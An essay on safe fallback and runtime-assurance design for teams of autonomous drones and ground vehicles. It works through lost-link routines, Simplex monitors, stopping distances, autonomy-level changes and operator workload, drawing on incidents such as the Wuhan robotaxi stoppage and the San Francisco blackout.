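The largest of these stoppages happened on public roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic across the city. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and that nobody was injured. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

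*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Wang also mentions videos of other cars being hit from behind.

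Officials have given no cause beyond a suspected "system failure". City officials promised in April to publish their findings, but in July The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. The cause was still undisclosed in September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described the service's partial return to Wuhan.

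A lost connection is the leading explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a break between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary by 数智研究社, states as fact that such a break triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but gives no source, so it adds little support for Zhu's inference.

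Whatever the cause, stopping in a traffic lane was a poor choice if the cars could still drive. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The passenger's account suggests at least one car could move, although it does not show whether the car's software or a remote operator was driving. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought the "safe stop" might not have allowed for a large-scale failure. Other drivers can go around one stopped car, but a hundred stopped cars can block the roads that police and recovery crews need to reach them.

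### When the lost-link routine itself fails

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a tonne, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that its program should have returned it to base but that it instead flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. It was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control by moving to another ground station and landed it safely.

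The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and made it abandon the routine. Perhaps the software registered the link as restored and did not restart the timer when contact was lost again. This is a guess, because the published accounts do not describe the code, but such a programming mistake would be easy to make.

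A single command should therefore never cancel a fallback. D4 could require ten seconds of steady heartbeats and a deliberate request from its authorised operator, and its timer should keep running while it waits for them. D4 also needs to check that the fallback is working. If it is supposed to be flying home but moves more than 100 metres from its planned route, separate software should make it circle or land. Comparing its position with the route is better than checking whether it is getting closer to home, because a safe route may first lead away from home to avoid a ridge.

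While off course, the Fire Scout used its transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft, to signal to air-traffic controllers that it had lost contact. The search vehicles should likewise broadcast their position and current fallback, because a helicopter crew may receive D5's broadcast even when the command post cannot.

### A ranked set of fallbacks

A vehicle may also be unable to go on because its battery is low, a motor has failed or smoke is blocking its cameras. A single ordered list of fallbacks can cover both these cases and a lost link if each fallback requires less capability from the vehicle than the one above it.

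| Rank | Fallback | What must still work | When to move down the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue the approved task for a limited time | Everything the task needs except the link | Time runs out or the surroundings change |
| 2 | Wait at an assigned place | Navigation, and power for the wait and the trip home | Power falls to the reserve |
| 3 | Go to the assigned landing, mooring or parking site | Navigation, and power for the trip and the queue | The site or route is closed |
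| 4 | Go to the nearest approved alternative | Navigation, and power for a shorter trip | No alternative is within reach |
| 5 | Land, anchor or pull over nearby, clear of people and routes | Steering and sensing for a minute or so | The vehicle is losing control |
| 6 | Stop at once, or end the flight where it will do least harm | Almost nothing | There is nothing below this |

The vehicle starts at the highest rank that its condition and permissions allow. If D4's radio has failed, it can start at rank 1, but if its battery is failing, it may have to start at rank 4. The Wuhan cars apparently went straight to rank 6, although at least one could probably have managed rank 5.

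Before accepting a fallback, the vehicle must check that the place will stay safe until someone arrives and that stopping there will not block anyone's way out. It must keep checking after it stops. If G2 parks at rank 5 and the fire approaches, it should move to a clearing, which is rank 4. A vehicle may move up the list to reach a safer place, but only a human may return it to its task.

The ranking applies to one vehicle, so the team needs its own safe state, in which the combined risk from all its vehicles is acceptable. That includes the risk they pose to one another and to people who need the same tracks and airspace. The safe state also has to last, because people can take back only a few vehicles at a time. The risk from landing grows with the number of vehicles, as at the Sydney drone show. If each landing on unprepared ground has a 2% chance of hitting someone or starting a fire,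 the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%.

For the search team, a suitable state might have A1 and A2 on their own landing strip, D1 to D3 on a western pad, D4 to D6 on an eastern pad, and each ground vehicle in a separate clearing. If each landing takes 90 seconds, all aircraft are down within 3 minutes at the strip and 4.5 minutes at the pads. If smoke closes the eastern pad and the western one is two minutes away, D4 to D6 arrive while the first three drones are still landing, and the last drone is down after 9 minutes. One aborted landing would raise that to 10.5 minutes and exceed the 10-minute reserve, so even this arrangement needs a reserve of about 12 minutes.

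### When must a vehicle keep working?

Any vehicle, not only an aircraft, needs fail-operational design if it could not otherwise reach a safe state after a failure. Only the functions it needs to reach that state must keep working, and only for as long as it needs them. A car pulling over may need steering, brakes and sensors for half a minute. G2 needs none of these functions if it breaks down in an empty clearing, but if it breaks down on the only track out of the valley, it needs enough drive to crawl off the track.

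The time it takes to land matters because the backup can fail too. Suppose A1's backup flight computer fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If A1 is ten minutes from a landing site when the main computer fails, the chance that the backup fails before it lands is about 1 in 6,000. If A1 is two hours away, the chance is about 1 in 500. Preparing a closer landing site can therefore improve safety as much as buying a better backup. These figures assume that the two computers share no cause of failure, such as a common power supply.

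A vehicle that loses only its link can still steer and sense its surroundings, so it does not need backup hardware to reach the roadside. If that is what happened to the Wuhan cars, they could have pulled over with better instructions. If something on board failed, they would have needed backup hardware. Until the cause is disclosed, other operators cannot tell which remedy applies.

Stopping one vehicle can disrupt the rest of the team. Suppose A1 relays messages to the ground vehicles and develops a minor engine fault. Landing immediately is safest for A1 but would cut off G1 to G4. It is better for A2 to carry a second relay so that A1 can land at once. Without a second relay, the commander has to decide before launch how long A1 may keep flying with a fault, because the fault may appear when A1 is out of contact.

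## How is a vehicle kept within the autonomy it has been given?

A lost link or a low battery is a clear trigger for a vehicle's fallback. Software can also issue a bad command while everything on board is working, for example by sending G1 into a bend too fast. Runtime assurance guards against this with a simple, verified monitor that replaces a complex controller's commands before the vehicle crosses a safety limit.

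The complex controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a runtime assurance system that predicts collisions with the ground, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

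### A complex controller with a simple backup

A common design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to 1998. It has four parts:

- The complex controller drives the vehicle almost all the time. It may be a learned network that nobody can fully verify.
- The backup controller does something simple, such as braking in a straight line, which engineers can verify.
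- The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe.
- The switch passes on commands from one controller at a time.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this design for unmanned aircraft and adds a component that checks incoming data. It also defines two boundaries. The outer one is the limit of safe operation, and the runtime assurance has failed if the vehicle crosses it. The backup takes over when the vehicle reaches the inner one, so the space between them has to be large enough for the backup to keep the vehicle from crossing the outer one.

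The protection covers only conditions in which both the monitor and a backup work. If engineers have verified G1's brakes only on slopes of up to 15 degrees, G1 has no assured backup on a steeper track and should not drive there. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the protective parts need the level of assurance that the complex controller's job demands. This arrangement lets engineers update the complex controller without verifying everything again.

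The backup may be hard to verify beforehand, for instance if it is also a learned network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In G1, the monitor could store one plan for stopping safely and replace it only with a newer plan that passes the same check.

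### When must the backup take over?

A vehicle can be within every limit now and still be certain to break one soon. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit the wall, but it cannot stop in time.

The switching rule therefore needs two sets. The constraint set, A, contains every state that breaks no limit now. The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle inside A from then on:

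S = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and φ(t; x) is its state after t seconds under the backup. At each step, the monitor predicts x′, the state that the vehicle will reach if it follows the complex controller for one more step:

- If x′ is in S, the complex controller stays in control.
- If x′ is not in S, the backup takes over now.

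A vehicle that starts in S stays there, because the monitor passes only commands that keep it in S, and the backup never takes it out of S. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same check and notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle.

Because no computer can simulate the backup forever, the monitor simulates it for a fixed time and checks that it ends in a state the vehicle can hold. For G1 that state is a standstill where the fire will not reach, and for A1 it is a circle clear of hills and other aircraft.

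### Stopping distance and spacing

Suppose G1 is on an open road at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With no delay, G1 needs 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, G1 travels 5 metres before it starts braking and needs 30 metres in total. If a remote driver has to respond over a link, with a total delay of 1.5 seconds, G1 needs 40 metres.

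| Speed | Braking alone | Onboard monitor, 0.5-second delay | Remote driver, 1.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.25 m | 8.75 m | 13.75 m |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 30 m | 40 m |

The delay has to include everything from the sensor reading to when the brakes engage. The monitor also needs a margin for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the safe region by the most the state can change in one time step. With ten checks a second, G1 moves at most 1 metre between them, so the trigger should be at 31 metres.

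The gap needed between two vehicles depends on how the one in front might stop. Suppose G2 follows G1 at the same speed. If G1 could hit a fallen tree and stop instantly, G2 needs a gap of 30 metres, or 40 if someone is driving it remotely. If G1 can stop only by braking normally, it travels another 25 metres, so a gap of 5 metres is just enough under the monitor and 15 under a remote driver. These smaller gaps assume that both vehicles brake equally hard. If a full water tank reduces G2's braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, G2 needs 38 metres to stop, and the gap under the monitor must increase from 5 metres to 13.

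A team that mixes levels of autonomy therefore cannot use one spacing for all its vehicles. Two vehicles approaching each other head-on need a gap equal to the sum of their stopping distances, which is 70 metres if one has an onboard monitor and the other a remote driver. The required gap also changes during a handover. If G2 is 30 metres behind G1, it has to drop back to 40 metres or slow to about 8.3 metres per second before Operator 2 starts driving it remotely.

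The onboard monitor can keep working while Operator 2 drives. G2 could then stop within 30 metres for anything the monitor detects, such as a tree or another vehicle. It would still need 40 metres to stop for hazards that only Operator 2 recognises, such as a hiker waving for it to stop.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that intervenes too early causes problems. The high-level requirements for Auto GCAS, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

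In a 1995 study, the developers measured how late the system could intervene. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an intervention would not count as a nuisance if it came within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. A forest vehicle can probably use a wider margin, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. But if each of the 12 monitors raises one false alarm in 100 hours, the team gets one about every eight hours.

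Near the trigger, control can also jump back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. G1 brakes, becomes safe again, speeds up and brakes once more. A safety filter is an alternative that changes the command as little as possible. If the planner commands 10 metres per second and only 8 is safe, the filter passes on 8. Hobbs and colleagues say that these filters remove the chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters and prefers Simplex. For G1, the simplest remedy is to latch the backup, keeping it in control until the vehicle has stopped and the track has been clear for several seconds.

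### Limits on time, area and movement

The US Department of Defense recommends that any autonomous function that could affect safety have limits on how long it may run, where it may run and how it may move the vehicle. For G3, these limits might be 20 minutes without a report, the assigned sector and a top speed of 10 metres per second.

As with an obstacle, a vehicle must react before it reaches a limit, so each limit needs a trigger set inside it. At 25 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, A1 turns in a circle of about 110 metres in radius. If it is heading straight for the edge of its permitted area, it must start turning about 123 metres away, allowing for a half-second delay. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German cargo aircraft project whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it away from populated places. Ending the flight is a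 sensible last resort over empty land, but A1 should turn back first when it is over a burning forest with people in it.

The department's 2021 guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a human or software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. Deterministic software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so engineers can verify it even if they cannot verify the planner. At a checkpoint for G3:

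1. The checkpoint sends G3's planner a task, such as visiting a hut.
2. The planner returns a route.
3. The checkpoint tests the route against the limits on time, area and movement.
4. If the route passes and G3 may choose its own routes, the checkpoint authorises it.
5. If the function needs human approval, the checkpoint sends the route and the test results to the commander, who accepts or rejects it.

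A checkpoint tests G3's plan before it starts, and a Simplex monitor checks the vehicle as it moves. A vehicle needs both because a tree can fall across its route after the plan has passed the checkpoint.

### Raising and lowering a level during a mission

Flexible autonomy, in the guide's terms, means being able to turn autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming the vehicle. It lets the commander give G2 more freedom as it proves reliable and take that freedom back if it does not.

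Raising a level removes a human check, so it should need more authority than lowering one. The team could use these rules:

| Change | Who may make it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| G2 goes from remote driving to choosing its own routes | The commander | Sensors, backup, map and spacing |
| D4 starts asking for approval at each turn of its search pattern | Operator 3 or the commander | That Operator 3 has time to answer |
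| An operator takes over D4's steering | The operator, with the commander's authorisation | That D4 is hovering and the operator has its status |
| G2 stops because it is about to cross a limit | The onboard monitor | Only the switching rule |

Lowering a vehicle's level of autonomy can be dangerous if it hands work to a person too suddenly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments suggesting that people can need more than 20 seconds to take over a highly automated river vessel, even in simple situations. At 10 metres per second, G1 would travel 200 metres in 20 seconds, so it should stop or slow down before requesting a driver.

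Operators in the field should not be able to turn off every function. The guide allows designers to restrict control over functions that exist specifically to reduce risk, such as obstacle avoidance. Turning off one function can accidentally disable another. In one of the guide's examples, removing an aircraft's remote control also removes the checks on its incoming messages, and a corrupted message then crashes its software. The guide calls for a safety assessment of every combination of functions, but ten functions that can be switched independently give 1,024 combinations. Grouping the functions into a few tested packages, such as "search", "escape" and "remote driving", makes the assessment manageable.

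The software can also request the change itself. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system for sending relief convoys through an earthquake zone. The system divides the map into cells, estimates the chance of crossing each one, and multiplies those chances along a route. It may ask for human help if the risk could exceed a threshold set by the user. For example, a route through 20 cells, each with a 99% chance of success, has about an 82% chance overall. If the user had set a minimum of 90%, the system would ask for help.

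Multiplying the cells' chances of being passable assumes that the cells are independent, which would not hold in smoke or fire. If cells tend to become impassable together, the product understates the chance of getting through a single route. A second route under the same smoke is also a weaker backup than it looks, as are spare vehicles that share a cause of failure. The commander should therefore see each route's score and any hazards the routes share.

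### How mode confusion arises

A level change is complete only when the vehicle and the people around it agree on the new level. The vehicle should check that it is in a safe state, then change level and report the level it is actually running at, which may differ from the one requested. Operator 3 should confirm the report before relying on it.

People lose track of modes most easily when software changes them. Suppose G1's monitor stops it because a branch is blocking the track. A volunteer thinks G1 has broken down and kneels in front of it to find the fault. The branch blows away, the monitor returns control to the planner, and G1 starts to move. The monitor and the planner both worked as designed, but nobody told the volunteer that the stop was temporary. A clear light on G1 would help, and after a long stop G1 should wait for a human to release it.

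Auto GCAS must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. The US guide similarly calls for operators to know when autonomous behaviours are in use, and suggests separating the controls for AI functions from the others. These measures would help Operator 3 less if each of the six drones were at a different level. Keeping them all at one level, with exceptions marked prominently, is probably safer than adjusting each drone's level to suit the moment.

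### Blending human and machine commands

Control does not always have to belong wholly to a person or wholly to software. In the simplest form of blending, the vehicle follows a weighted average:

command = α × human command + (1 − α) × machine command

The value α sets the human's share of control, from 0 (the machine has full control) to 1 (the human does). Averaging their commands can be dangerous, because if Operator 1 steers A1 left around a hill and the autopilot steers right, an equal blend sends A1 straight into the hill.

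*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) avoids this by preserving the kind of manoeuvre the pilot chose. It considers an aircraft that meets another while its link to the pilot has a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Before the flight, the method calculates how long the aircraft can wait for the pilot, given the two aircraft's relative positions and motion and the ways the other might turn, climb or change speed. If the pilot's command arrives in time, the software adjusts it to suit the new situation. If time runs out, the onboard collision-avoidance system acts alone.

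In 10,000 simulated encounters, the method caused no near mid-air collisions and raised the use of pilot commands by 15.81% over the onboard system alone. In 84% of cases, blending let the aircraft follow the pilot's preferred approach. Zero events in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The result also depends on how well the simulation represents pilots and other aircraft.

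Blending suits the search team best when a person supplies the intention and software makes it safe. Operator 1 might choose "pass left of the hill" while the autopilot sets the bank angle. Operator 1 would remain the sole control entity. The display should show how far the autopilot has changed the command. Otherwise, Operator 1 may keep pushing against a correction without realising the autopilot is making it.

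### Planners that learn or use language

Some hazards depend on what an object means as well as where it is. A flag on a small boat may mean that divers are below, but a collision-avoidance system detects only a boat to steer around. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, could choose a vessel's fallback in such cases.

In the Semantic Lookout system, a fast detector first detects that the scene is unusual. Separate software then draws short, numbered paths that stay on the water, and a language model selects one or commands the vessel to hold position. An operator can immediately override the choice with a joystick at any time, and the model cannot change the overall voyage plan.

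On 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched human judgement better than simple geometry-only rules did, and took the vessel further from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. One run on the water showed that the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover. These results are good evidence that the idea is feasible, but 40 scenes and one run are too few to estimate how often it would fail. Ten seconds is also too long for an obstacle close ahead, since a boat moving at 2 metres per second would travel 20 metres in that time.

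The language model chooses the fallback but should not count as the verified backup. Its safety depends on the list of paths and on the joystick. If the camera software mistakes a mudbank for water, the list may contain an unsafe path, and if the operator's link is down, the joystick does not work. A separate depth sensor and an onboard monitor would protect against both failures.

Letting a planner retry until a plan passes raises the chance that an unsafe plan is accepted. If a monitor wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe plans and the planner submits 100 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that standard analyses usually consider only one output at each decision, and proves a form of the guarantee that holds when the planner retries.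 The monitor still needs to be accurate, and the team should limit the number of attempts and switch to the backup when they run out.

Learning during a mission can invalidate earlier tests. Under the US guide, newly learned behaviour could not affect safety functions until someone had validated it, and the operator could turn learning off. If only D3 keeps learning, Operator 3 also has to supervise two kinds of drone that look identical.

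### A bad plan that breaks no limit

G2 could drive smoothly, avoid every tree and still skip the hut where a hiker is waiting. A monitor that checks only distances and speeds would not intervene.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this problem in a driving simulator. They gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its budget for the journey. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or unable to finish its mission. They ran 108 trials with each method:

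| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks only the present state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor's zero is unsurprising because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults but did not improve the completion rate, apparently because it often detected them too late. In a separate test, looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, four steps 72% and eight steps 73%, so most of the benefit came from the first few steps.

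Better detection did not prevent every failure. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failures of their own monitor and found that the fallback had activated in all of them but was not enough. Of the 30, 24 involved a breach of ordinary driving safety. The fallback mainly kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which cannot bring it back to a checkpoint it has missed. G2 would need a planner or a person able to find a new route to the hut. The faults in the trials also matched the kinds the monitor looked for, so the 73% figure does not estimate how well it would handle unexpected ones.

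### Wrong readings and vehicles that block each other

A correct monitor can still be wrong if its data is bad. Suppose G1's speed sensor reads 10 metres per second when the true speed is 12. The monitor allows 30 metres for stopping, but G1 needs 42. If the planner and the monitor use the same sensor, they share the error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this common-cause failure when a safety filter relies on the same corrupted camera feed or map as the planner. Old data has a similar effect. At 10 metres per second, a position that is half a second old is wrong by 5 metres.

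ASTM's remedy is to check whether independent measurements agree. G1 could compare its wheel speed with its satellite position and a motion sensor. If they disagree, it should assume the highest plausible speed and slow down. This catches errors that make the sensors disagree, but not an obstacle that none of them can detect, such as a track undermined by water.

A safety filter needs the action, the vehicle's state and the limits in a form it can evaluate (*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, 2026), and some limits are hard to express that way. Software can easily check "Stay 30 metres from a person" if the sensors can find the person, but to check "Do not block someone's escape" it must predict where people will want to go.

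Monitors can conflict even when each works correctly. One monitor on D1 may call for a climb to avoid a hill while another calls for a descent to avoid D2. ASTM requires a single arbiter within a vehicle, with a clear order of priority. Conflicts between vehicles are harder to resolve. If D1 and D2 approach head-on and both climb, they may still collide, so they need a shared rule, such as both turning right.

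Safety limits can also leave vehicles deadlocked. Suppose G1 and G2 meet on a track with room for only one. Their monitors stop them at a safe distance, and neither can move forward without breaking its limit. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a method for planning several robots' paths together, is meant to reduce such deadlocks. It relaxes the constraints early in planning and tightens them towards the end. It also adds intermediate goals, such as points along a corridor, to keep the robots moving.

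The ground vehicles could use a simpler rule, under which the one nearer a passing place reverses. If the distances are equal, the lower-numbered vehicle goes first. Each vehicle needs permission to reverse and a sensor that covers the track behind it. If neither has moved after a minute, they should report the blockage to the commander.

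## How many vehicles can people take back at once?

The commander can probably sort out one blocked track in a minute or two. But several vehicles may need help at the same time, and the search team has only three operators. How many vehicles they can take back at once depends on how long each one needs attention and how long the others can safely wait.

### Fan-out in routine work

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can manage at once. The usual estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it going again:

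fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can search for 10 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of Operator 3's attention. While D1 searches alone, Operator 3 has time for five other drones, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

The team has exactly six drones, but with that many Operator 3 is always busy, and the schedule works only if the drones need help strictly in turn. If they need help at random, some need it at the same time and have to wait. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary randomly around their averages, the average wait is 2.8 minutes with six drones, 1.3 minutes with four and 0.8 minutes with three. To keep the average wait under a minute, Operator 3 can manage three drones, half as many as the formula gives.

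Losing awareness of a vehicle also lowers the fan-out. When Operator 3 returns to D1 after dealing with the others, they need time to work out where D1 is and what has changed. If that takes a minute, the interaction time rises to 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 4.

The formula describes routine work because it assumes that vehicles need help at different times. If smoke or a failed radio affects the whole team, every neglect time can fall to zero together. A more useful figure is then the time until the last vehicle is under control. For n vehicles and c operators:

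time = (n ÷ c, rounded up) × interaction time

If three operators divide 12 vehicles equally, each has to take back four, one at a time. At 2 minutes per vehicle, this takes 8 minutes. If the vehicles had to be under control within 5 minutes, the operators could take back only six, two each.

The order in which the team takes vehicles back also matters. Once Operators 1 and 2 start flying A1 and A2 by hand, they cannot leave those vehicles. If they take A1 and A2 back first, Operator 3 has to deal with the other ten vehicles alone, which takes 20 minutes. If the autopilots can keep A1 and A2 circling safely until the other ten are dealt with, the team needs only the original 8 minutes.

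### When requests arrive faster than answers

Larger services often share a pool of operators among all their vehicles. Suppose 40 vehicles each request help every 20 minutes, and each request takes an operator 2 minutes to answer. Together, the vehicles send 2 requests a minute. Five operators can answer 2.5 a minute, so they are busy 80% of the time.

If a blackout triples the requests, 6 arrive each minute against the same capacity of 2.5. The queue would grow by 3.5 a minute, or 210 in an hour, if the requests kept coming at that rate. They cannot, because a vehicle that is waiting for one answer does not ask for another. As more vehicles stop, fewer are left to send requests:

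| Minutes after requests triple | Vehicles stopped | Of these, waiting for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 19 | 14 |
| 20 | 22 | 17 |
| Eventually | 23 | 18 |

The queue levels off when the moving vehicles send 2.5 requests a minute. Each moving vehicle now sends one every 6.7 minutes, so this happens when about 17 are moving (17 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 2.5) and 23 are stopped. An average of 18.3 vehicles are waiting, so the average wait is 18.3 ÷ 2.5, or just over 7 minutes. The queue stops growing only because more than half the fleet has stopped and is sending no new requests.

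Most of the growth happens in the first ten minutes, which leaves little time to call in more staff. If requests return to normal, the operators still need about 16 minutes to clear the queue because new requests keep arriving.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told state regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

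Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

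Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two for each of the 829 cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakes stops for cars when it describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the queue.

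A small share of the stops did serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m., met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned companies to avoid that area. A third car obstructed firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote agents probably does not explain it.

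Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Cancelling new trips does not take cars off the street, and those returning to depots probably still had to cross dark junctions.

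CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Neither filing mentions this, and the flood of requests implies that many cars were still connected. The cause matters because adding agents would not help a car that cannot reach them.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. SFCTA lists further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports new complaints about Waymo cars adding to heavy traffic on 4 July 2026. The cause is not known, so these complaints are weak evidence about whether the changes work.

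### How many cars does each agent support?

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company kept the number of stops confidential at a regulators' conference on 9 January. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, according to SFCTA, it declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

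Waymo had already published part of the answer in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. CBS News reports that the company also gave the figure of 70 at the hearing. But that figure describes an ordinary moment in February, and the number of agents available to San Francisco during the blackout is still unknown.

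One agent for 43 cars may be reasonable. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says an agent typically spends only seconds on a request before returning to a shared pool. If each request takes 10 seconds and all the cars are on the road, a fan-out of 43 requires a neglect time of at least 42 × 10 = 420 seconds, or 7 minutes. Outsiders cannot check whether the cars achieve this. The office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven self-driving companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

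### Experiments with one person and many vehicles

Most estimates of fan-out for aircraft come from simulators. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in earlier studies. Software did the basic flying in every case. The number was about four or five when software also gave some help with navigation and needed a human's approval for decisions about the task. It rose to between 8 and 12 when the software could act on either navigation or the task unless a human stopped it.

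These figures are rough because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of autonomy afterwards, and the earlier studies mostly relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable. Except for one study of air traffic control, each used only one type of vehicle. A search team with three types would probably have a lower limit, because an operator who switches from a drone to a ground vehicle also has to switch controls, maps and habits.

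Cummings and Mitchell examine overload more closely in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a military mission with timed targets. Each person had one of four levels of automated help and completed two sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

With 7 events, the level of help made little difference. With 13 events, scores generally fell, most of all for people whose software highlighted future busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Those participants kept asking to postpone targets, which gave them more to do. Each level had only three participants, so this is weak evidence against any particular kind of help, but it shows that advice can add to an operator's work.

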